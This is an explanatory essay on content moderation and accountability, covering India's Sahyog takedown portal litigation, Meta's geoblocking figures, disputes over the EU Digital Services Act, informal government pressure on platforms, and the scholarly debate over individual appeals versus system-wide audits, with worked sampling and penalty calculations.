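India's Home Ministry opened the Sahyog portal in 2024 to send removal notices to platforms. The dispute over the portal involves two sections of the Information Technology Act. Section 69A lets the government order platforms to block content on certain grounds, such as national security. Rules from 2009 require a committee to examine the request and officials to try to hear the person who posted the content. Section 79 protects platforms from liability for users' posts, but under Section 79(3)(b) a platform loses that protection if it doesn't remove unlawful content after the government notifies it.

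Sahyog notices rely on Section 79(3)(b). Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* explains X's argument that this section only sets a condition for legal protection, and that officials who want to block a post must use Section 69A and its safeguards. A platform can technically ignore a Sahyog notice, but it may then have to answer for the post in court. In the cost formula, the notice raises L, the cost of leaving the post up, even though no judge has ruled the post unlawful.

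The Karnataka High Court dismissed X's challenge in September 2025. *HC junks X plea against portal* (Arvind, 2025) quotes Justice M Nagaprasanna describing the portal as an "instrument of public good". The court also held that X, as a foreign company, couldn't rely on the constitutional right to free speech, according to JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025). This is a serious weakness in the ruling, because most of the posts belong to Indian users, who have that right but may not know that an official asked for the removal. In a statement published by The Wire (2025), X pointed out that the Bombay High Court had found a similar system unconstitutional.

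X was then the only large technology company that hadn't joined the portal, but it still complied with most government removal requests. LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC* reports that X told the court it had complied with 26,641 of the 29,118 requests it received in the first half of 2025, or 91%. This supports X's claim that it respects Indian law, but it also suggests that even the most reluctant platform rarely protects its users from such requests.

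X appealed in November 2025. In July 2026, before the appeal judges had ruled, the Supreme Court paused that case and three others while it considered whether to hear them itself, as the government had requested. The Bombay High Court then adjourned its two cases indefinitely on 11 September, according to Benwal's *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (2026). X has also asked the Gujarat High Court to change a direction requiring the company to join Sahyog (LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026)).

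The Supreme Court of India's October 2026 order in *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026) discusses a new use for the Sahyog portal, as part of a national database of hashes and web addresses for child abuse material, with safeguards that include notice and a complaints procedure. The judges expect the portal to do much more than it can now, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). If they take over the four cases, they will have to rule on the legality of a system that they want the government to expand.

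### Three hours to comply

In February 2026, India cut the time platforms have to comply with a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three. It also cut the deadline for acting on complaints about intimate images from 24 hours to two. Three hours leaves little time for a lawyer to review a notice, and even less for the platform to hear from the user. The EU's deadline for removing terrorist content is shorter, at one hour, but users can challenge the removal orders.

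India had added some protection a few months earlier, in November 2025. Only senior officials can now send Section 79(3)(b) notices, and in the police the sender must be a specially authorised officer of at least the rank of deputy inspector general. Each notice must include its legal basis and reasons, and a senior official must review the notices every month.

These limits may not work well in practice. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, describes two police notices against posts by Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist. One post showed a Hindu activist announcing a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other showed pilgrims who had blocked a highway. Gupta says that inspectors, who rank far below a deputy inspector general, sent both notices, and that the inspectors' superiors told him they knew nothing about the notices. If he is right, the seniority rule should have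 stopped the notices before anyone considered the posts. Gupta could at least object publicly, because X had told him about the notices.

Courts can help users who have lawyers, but few freelance journalists could take a case as far as India's Supreme Court. In August 2026 the court told Meta to restore the pages of the Gujarat branch of the Aam Aadmi Party, a national opposition party, once the party's objectionable posts were gone (Bakshi (2026), in *Supreme Court Directs Meta To Restore AAP Gujarat's Facebook, Instagram Pages*).

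### Automatic blocking by country

Meta restricted more than 41,000 pieces of content in India in the second half of 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier, according to Singh. India accounted for about 0.15% of the more than 27 million restrictions Meta made worldwide under local law in those six months.

Meta says the high total comes mainly from a few countries where the law requires it to restrict content automatically. The worldwide figure was over 35 million in the first half of the year, and Meta attributes the later fall to "a slight reduction in automated geoblocks in Indonesia". A geoblock hides content only from users in one country. Meta's Indonesian blocks peaked in early 2024.

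The fall of about 8 million shows that these totals are a poor measure of political freedom. A change to one filter in Indonesia can alter the total by more than everything Indian officials request in a year. Indonesia has also pressed platforms hard to block online gambling, so many of its restrictions may have nothing to do with politics, while the 41,000 Indian restrictions could include far more journalism.

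The content counted in these figures breaks local law but not Meta's own rules. An ordinary appeal can therefore fail even if the user is right that the post followed the Community Standards. The Oversight Board can't review the case, because its rules exclude content that Meta has blocked after a valid legal report. The user would have to challenge the government's position in that country's courts.

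A platform can sometimes resist a government's demands. Meta's *Content Restrictions* describes a case in which Vietnam demanded action against 100 pages and profiles of activists and political organisations abroad. Meta temporarily restricted 23 of them within Vietnam and told the users, but took no action on the other 77, although it risked penalties and restrictions on its services in the country. Such case-by-case decisions are hard to make when a filter automatically blocks millions of items.

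### Whether the DSA is censorship

In July 2025 the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives published a report accusing the EU of using the Digital Services Act to impose censorship worldwide. One of its main examples was an exercise from a Commission workshop for platforms, which treated an imaginary post with the words "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The post also contained a picture of a Muslim woman with a caption calling her a terrorist in disguise, which makes the example much less shocking than the phrase alone.

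A second report, in February 2026, had stronger evidence. The committee described years of private meetings in which the Commission urged platforms to tighten their rules. It also cited internal TikTok documents that linked changes in the company's worldwide rules to DSA compliance.

In December 2025 the US government barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressuring American platforms to suppress American opinions. One was Thierry Breton, who as a European commissioner had helped create the DSA. The others run organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, who lived in the United States, sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department was building a website where Europeans could read material that their governments had banned.

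The Commission replies that the DSA doesn't require platforms to remove lawful speech, and that it gives users new rights to be told the reasons for moderation decisions and to appeal them. It adds that platforms make more than 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms.

The DSA itself supports the Commission on the first point, since it creates no new categories of illegal speech and relies on national laws and other EU laws to define what is illegal. The rights are real too, since users have won tens of millions of internal appeals. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million for X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers, not for leaving posts up. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, while the DSA was in force, so Brussels evidently doesn't dictate them.

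But the 99% figure is poor evidence that governments aren't involved. If officials persuade a platform to forbid something in its terms, every removal under that rule will count as the company's own decision. A similar database in China might also attribute most removals to company rules, because companies there remove the content themselves.

The DSA gives the Commission some leverage over platforms. The largest ones must assess and reduce risks to elections and "civic discourse", and the Commission can fine them if they do too little. Because lawful posts can create these risks, a platform might decide that stricter rules are the safest way to satisfy the Commission. It might also apply them worldwide, since a single set of rules is cheaper to run. The TikTok documents suggest that this has happened at least once, but they don't show how many lawful posts TikTok removed as a result.

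Europe's public database can't settle the worldwide claim, because it doesn't show whether a post that disappeared in Europe also disappeared in Ohio.

### Pressure without an order

When a European authority formally orders a platform to remove a post, the order must cite a law and explain how to challenge it. Meta (2025) says it checks the legal validity of every such order from an EU country. If an official instead complains in a private meeting or a letter, the user has no comparable order to appeal.

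The best-known European example came in August 2024, when Breton published a letter to Elon Musk shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. The letter reminded Musk of X's duties under the DSA and of the Commission's powers. The Commission said it hadn't approved the letter's timing or wording. X broadcast the interview anyway, but a smaller company might have cancelled it, and Trump could not then have appealed against the letter because it didn't order anything.

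American officials use the same method. In October 2025 Facebook removed a group that shared sightings of immigration agents in Chicago after the Justice Department contacted Meta. Meta said the group had broken its rules against coordinated harm, so any statistics would count the removal as an ordinary company decision. This makes the US government a doubtful judge of the complaints about Europe, though it doesn't refute them.

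Users who suspect this kind of pressure find it very hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that people who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts about Covid-19 and elections lacked standing to sue, largely because they couldn't link particular removals to particular officials. Platforms often had their own reasons to remove the same material.

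Meta publishes how many requests it receives from EU governments to act on content under local law or its own rules, broken down by country and type of violation. Gupta or a Facebook group's organiser can't learn from a total whether an official asked about their own posts. They would know only if the platform named the authority in its notice to the user, including when it removes the post under its own rules. Neither a notice nor a total would record a meeting in which officials pressed for a change of policy without mentioning any post, so governments would have to publish those contacts themselves.

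## Individual appeals or oversight of the whole system

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argues that users cannot appeal many of the most important decisions about online speech, because companies make them before anyone has published a post. For example, no user can appeal against a private meeting in which officials persuaded a platform to tighten its rules. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek calls the usual remedy of giving users more rights of appeal "accountability theatre". Other legal scholars reply that a platform owes an answer to a person it has wronged, however well its system works on average.

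### Douek's case against relying on appeals

Douek (2021) argues in *Governing Online Speech* that large platforms moderate too much content to avoid mistakes, so the useful questions are how many to accept and which kind to prefer. Early in the pandemic, for example, Facebook banned advertisements for masks, and its enforcement also caught volunteers making masks. A looser filter would have spared the volunteers but let through more advertisements, perhaps for counterfeits. An appeal can restore a volunteer's post, but it can't settle how strict the filter should be.

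Much moderation also has little to do with the content of a single post. In *The Sunday Show* (Hendrix, 2022), a podcast, Douek gives the example of Russian influence operations around the 2016 American election. Many of the posts were harmless, and some showed Bernie Sanders colouring books. Platforms objected because the accounts worked together and hid who ran them. A reviewer who saw only the colouring book would find nothing wrong. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), which summarises a draft by Douek, reports that security teams often handle such cases and refuse to explain them because an explanation could help the next operation.

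The people who appeal are also unrepresentative. Douek cites figures from Meta's Oversight Board, which received 20 appeals from people whose own Facebook posts had been removed for every one from someone who wanted another person's post taken down. People care more about their own posts, so this ratio doesn't show that Facebook wrongly removed posts 20 times as often as it wrongly left them up. At Appeals Centre Europe the imbalance was reversed, partly because campaign groups submit disputes in bulk. Both patterns support Douek's point, since motivation and organisation determine which mistakes are reviewed.

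A successful appeal restores one post but usually doesn't fix the cause of the mistake. More detailed explanations and human reviewers cost money and slow moderation down, and Douek sees no evidence that they necessarily make decisions more accurate.

Douek therefore wants regulators to look at how companies design their systems. Platforms would publish annual plans explaining how they will enforce their rules and guard against failures, and would disclose informal requests from governments. They would also separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or lobbying, who have interfered with enforcement at Facebook. Douek would keep a collective form of appeal. In an "aggregated claim", a reviewer would examine all decisions against users under one kind of rule over a certain period and look for a common fault.

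### The case for a right to an answer

The classic argument for individual rights against automated decisions concerns governments. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes a computer system that Colorado introduced in September 2004 to decide who should receive welfare benefits. It made hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions, many because programmers had mistranslated the rules into code. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the system started to 7.4% in 2005. One fault apparently subjected breast cancer patients to income and asset limits that the law didn't allow. Even after years of repairs, people who lost their benefits couldn't readily tell whether the system was using incorrect facts about them or applying a rule that didn't exist.

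Citron thinks that one hearing could expose such a fault, but that American courts would probably consider the necessary expert too expensive. They weigh the cost of an extra procedure against its likely value. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to examine the software in a case about $2,000 of benefits. The fee is 25 times the amount in dispute, but if the expert finds a fault that would have cost 5,000 other people $2,000 each, the examination saves them $10 million. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues likewise argue in *Challenging the Machine* (2024) that individual challenges to government decisions can uncover systemic errors.

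Appeals are a poor way to estimate how common mistakes are, but they can reveal a cluster of identical mistakes that an audit might miss, as happened with the Colombian police cartoon. Suppose that the mistaken entry in Meta's image bank caused 2,150 removals, out of 100 million removals of all kinds. A random sample of 2,400 removals would have only about a 5% chance of including a copy of the cartoon. Yet nearly all the users who appealed won, which pointed directly to the faulty entry.

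Citron relies on constitutional duties that bind the American government but not private companies. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to oversight of whole systems. They classify possible rights by whether the law sets exact rules or general standards, and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or also defines what the person is entitled to. Germany's copyright law sets an exact rule by giving a reviewer one week to decide a complaint, so anyone can see when a platform is late. A general standard, such as a duty to act "without undue delay", leaves room for argument in every case.

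A high overall accuracy rate also doesn't help the people whose cases were decided wrongly. If an audit had found that 99% of Meta's account bans were correct, Camille Hanson, the English teacher whom Meta banned by mistake, would still have lost her accounts.

If formal appeals were removed, people with the right contacts could still appeal informally. Levesque (2024) calls elites' continued access to human judgement, while software makes decisions about everyone else, "analog privilege", and gives content moderation as an example. Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, recovered her accounts only after The New York Times intervened. A right of appeal at least gives people without such contacts a chance to have a decision corrected.

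### Which of Douek's premises survive

In her published reply, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) agrees that perfection is impossible and that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little. She objects to treating the two approaches as alternatives, because individual decisions are part of the system and understanding it requires studying them too. She also disputes Douek's account of earlier scholars, who in her view never reduced moderation to a series of court cases.

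Douek is right that errors are inevitable and that appeals are unrepresentative. Appeals also usually fix mistakes one at a time, but companies can use them to fix the cause as well. After the Brazilian breast cancer case, Meta improved software that had been removing other people's posts too. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, also finds that the Oversight Board has influenced Meta's policies. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussions wanted a successful challenge to correct shared databases of forbidden material as well as the user's post. Correcting these databases is becoming more important as companies start to share web addresses and usernames as well as hashes.

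Douek's 2022 claim that more procedure doesn't improve accuracy, made before the DSA applied, has become harder to defend. In the second half of 2025, platforms reversed their decisions after nearly 18 million European complaints. Some of those reversals may have been wrong, and nobody knows how many would have happened without the law, but it is very unlikely that most of them made moderation less accurate.

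Douek also doubts the value of reconsidering a Facebook post six months later, when it is no longer topical. That doubt is reasonable for a joke about the week's news but doesn't apply to an account that contains 20 years of photographs.

Klonick's other main objection is that plans and audits can also become theatre. She cites Ethan Bernstein's research on factories, where closer observation can lead workers to hide what they do. Europe's public database gives this worry some support, since X has filled it with implausible records for years. Klonick also fears giving a government agency power over the "quality" of moderation without defining the word. An agency could use that power to favour some opinions over others.

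Auditors can avoid part of this danger by checking only whether a platform followed its own published rules. But a platform could then reduce its error rate by making the rules vaguer, because almost no removal would count as a mistake under a rule against "inappropriate content".

Collective challenges could combine the strengths of individual appeals and system-wide oversight. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for group rights to contest AI systems. Speakers of Maghrebi Arabic, for example, could ask a platform to re-examine every post in their dialect that one classifier removed. None of them would have to prove from a single post that the classifier was at fault.

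### What experiments and practitioners add

A better appeal form doesn't necessarily make people trust the decision. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several types of appeal in a large online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made participants rate automated moderation as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants challenged the decision itself, but also the use of automation, the system's inconsistency and the whole aim of moderating content.

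These results weaken the argument that appeals make people accept decisions they dislike. The experiment measured opinions, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that appeals fail to correct mistakes. A platform might reverse thousands of wrongful bans through a process that users still consider unfair.

People who run moderation systems also criticize them. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes design workshops with 33 professionals from technology companies and civil society. Participants agreed that good moderation should be consistent, sensitive to context, transparent and accountable, among other things. They thought companies fell short partly because they spent too little on safety and had business incentives that conflicted with it. This supports Douek's proposal to separate enforcement from growth. But a separate enforcement team can still lose its budget, and Meta's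 job cuts in 2026 included integrity staff.

Thirty-three volunteers can't show how common these problems are, and people who work in safety have an interest in larger safety budgets. Their accounts are more useful for explaining failures that other evidence has already established, such as appeals that nobody seems to read.

Platforms can also use AI to summarise a user's argument in an appeal and recommend a decision. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too much. Citron cites studies of automated systems in general, in which people examined a system's suggestions more critically if they had learned about this bias, and were less biased if they had to explain their reliance on the system. To test an appeals process, a platform could mix 100 recommendations that it knows to be wrong into its reviewers' ordinary work. If the reviewers approve 80 of them,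 they catch only a fifth of the model's mistakes.

### How 2,400 removals can measure the error rate of billions

An auditor can estimate the share of wrongful removals without relying on appeals by drawing removals at random and having people judge them again. The number needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the share of removals that are wrongful, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value that corresponds to 95% confidence. The auditor doesn't know p in advance, but p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so using 0.5 is the cautious choice. For a margin of two percentage points, n = 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0004, or 2,401. If 10% of the sample turns out to be wrongful, the margin is smaller, about 1.2 points.

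The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of removals. A platform with a billion removals needs a sample of 2,401, one with a million needs 2,395, and one with 10,000 needs about 1,940. If two people each spent five minutes on every removal in the largest sample, the work would take about 400 hours, which is very little for a company that decides millions of complaints every six months.

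A single sample, however, gives only an average across all removals. Suppose a platform removes 300 million pieces of spam and 10 million posts for violence and incitement. A random sample of 2,401 removals would contain about 77 for violence and incitement, and if half of those were wrongful, the margin of error for that category would be about 11 percentage points. The auditor must draw a separate sample for each kind of violation to get a reliable figure for it, and likewise for each language. Full samples for all 24 official EU languages would take about 9,600 hours, or roughly the annual work of six people, and it would be sensible to add Arabic and Turkish.

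An auditor also can't use a sample of removals to estimate how many violations the platform missed. That requires sampling posts that stayed up, and if 0.5% of those posts broke the rules, a sample of 2,401 would contain only about 12 violations. Measuring both kinds of error therefore requires reviewing many more posts than measuring wrongful removals alone.

The reviewers must first agree on what "wrongful" means. A post might follow the platform's rules but break the law, or break a rule that the reviewers consider unjust. They also need the context that the user would have supplied in an appeal. Even then, they will make mistakes. Suppose 5% of removals are truly wrongful, and the reviewers misjudge 5% of the correct removals and 10% of the wrongful ones. They will report that 9.25% of removals are wrongful, nearly twice the true figure. A larger sample would make them more confident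 in that estimate without correcting the error.

This problem is most serious for the hardest posts. Majumdar and colleagues, for instance, often disagreed with each other about Bluesky posts that two models had labelled differently. An auditor could address this by having several people judge each removal independently and publishing separate figures for clearly correct, clearly wrongful and disputed removals.

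The auditor should draw the sample from all removals, including posts whose authors have since deleted their accounts. If the platform drew it, it could leave out embarrassing cases. The platform would also have to keep removed posts long enough for someone to check them, which creates a privacy risk and requires strict limits on access.

### What the DSA's audits and risk assessments cover

The DSA already requires some oversight of whole systems. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their services, including their moderation systems, could contribute to risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to freedom of expression. They must also do so before introducing a function likely to have a critical effect on these risks, and replacing most human review with language models arguably counts as one.

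Article 37 of the DSA also requires these platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the platform has met its duties, and the platform must explain why if it rejects a recommendation. The audit mainly checks compliance, and a platform with a well-documented complaints procedure can still reject good complaints. The DSA doesn't require the auditor to publish an error rate from a random sample of removals, which would be the most useful addition.

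Platforms choose their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest, because a firm that is too critical may lose a client. But the DSA has rules to protect auditors' independence, and auditors have criticised platforms, for example over complaint handling. Risk assessments are easier to manipulate than audits, because the company describes both the risk and its own response. It can describe its policies and teams at length without committing to a number that somebody could later check.

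Douek welcomes risk assessments but worries that the DSA ties them to harms to society, because people disagree deeply about how harmful lawful speech is. She would prefer companies to assess what might stop them from enforcing their own rules properly. That would reduce the government's influence over lawful speech, but it would not fix a rule that is too broad.

### Bans, compensation and filters

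Other proposals would change the decisions themselves. The table compares them with random re-review and the DSA's audits.

| Design | What it corrects | Main cost | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random re-review | Unknown or hidden error rates | About 400 hours per sample | The platform makes its rules vaguer |
| DSA audits and risk assessments | Missing or weak procedures | Auditors' fees and staff time | The platform documents procedures that work badly |
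| Graduated penalties | Bans based on one or two mistakes | Real offenders stay longer | Offenders use up their warnings, then open new accounts |
| Human review before a ban | Obvious false accusations | Reviewers' time | Reviewers approve whatever the software recommends |
| Compensation | Thresholds that are too low | Payments and disputes | The platform rejects good appeals to avoid paying |
| User-chosen filters | One standard of taste for everybody | Building and maintaining the filters | The platform sets a strict default that few people change |

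Graduated penalties start with a warning and reach a ban only after repeated violations. Suppose someone publishes 1,000 permitted posts and the software has a 0.1% chance of wrongly removing each one. The user would have a 63% chance of being banned if one removal were enough, but only about a 0.4% chance if a ban took five. According to research that Blackwell cites, many users first learn of a rule by breaking it, often by accident, so warnings suit them too.

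The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If a classifier consistently misclassifies one person's satire, that person will collect five strikes almost as quickly as a real offender. Strikes should therefore expire, and platforms should recheck a user's earlier strikes after a successful appeal. Graduated penalties also don't suit the most serious accusations. No platform would give four warnings for child abuse images, and some of the worst mistaken bans involve that accusation.

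Human review before a ban would help most in those cases, but a platform can't have people review every account it closes. Facebook sent roughly 138 million records about accounts to the EU's database in six months, many of them probably about fake accounts. Reviewing each for two minutes would take about 5,400 people working full time. If 1% concerned established accounts with a real history, reviewing each of those for ten minutes would take about 270 people. In an urgent case, a platform could freeze the account at once, tell the owner, and have a person decide within a day or two whether to make the ban permanent. Protecting established accounts this way would give criminals more reason to buy or steal old ones, so age alone shouldn't protect an account.

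Compensation would make it more expensive for a platform to remove a lawful post. If a platform's costs lead it to remove anything with more than a 1% chance of being unlawful, making wrongful removal 11 times as expensive would raise that threshold to 10%. The platform would remove fewer lawful posts but leave more unlawful ones online, so compensation is poorly suited to intimate images.

Compensation of €5 for each of the 7.1 million decisions that TikTok reversed after complaints in late 2025 would have cost the company about €35 million and given it a reason to reverse fewer. It would be safer to require payment only when an outside body finds that the platform made a mistake, and only for significant losses, such as the income of someone who earns a living from a wrongly banned account.

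User-chosen filters address disagreements about nudity, insults and violent news footage, which arise even when nobody has made a mistake. If each user can decide whether to see such posts, hide them or cover them with a warning, a wrong label affects only viewers who chose that filter, though the author still loses part of the audience and may not know why. Filters can't replace removal when a post harms somebody who isn't looking at it. When a woman's former partner publishes an intimate picture of her, hiding it from her own view doesn't stop other people from seeing it.
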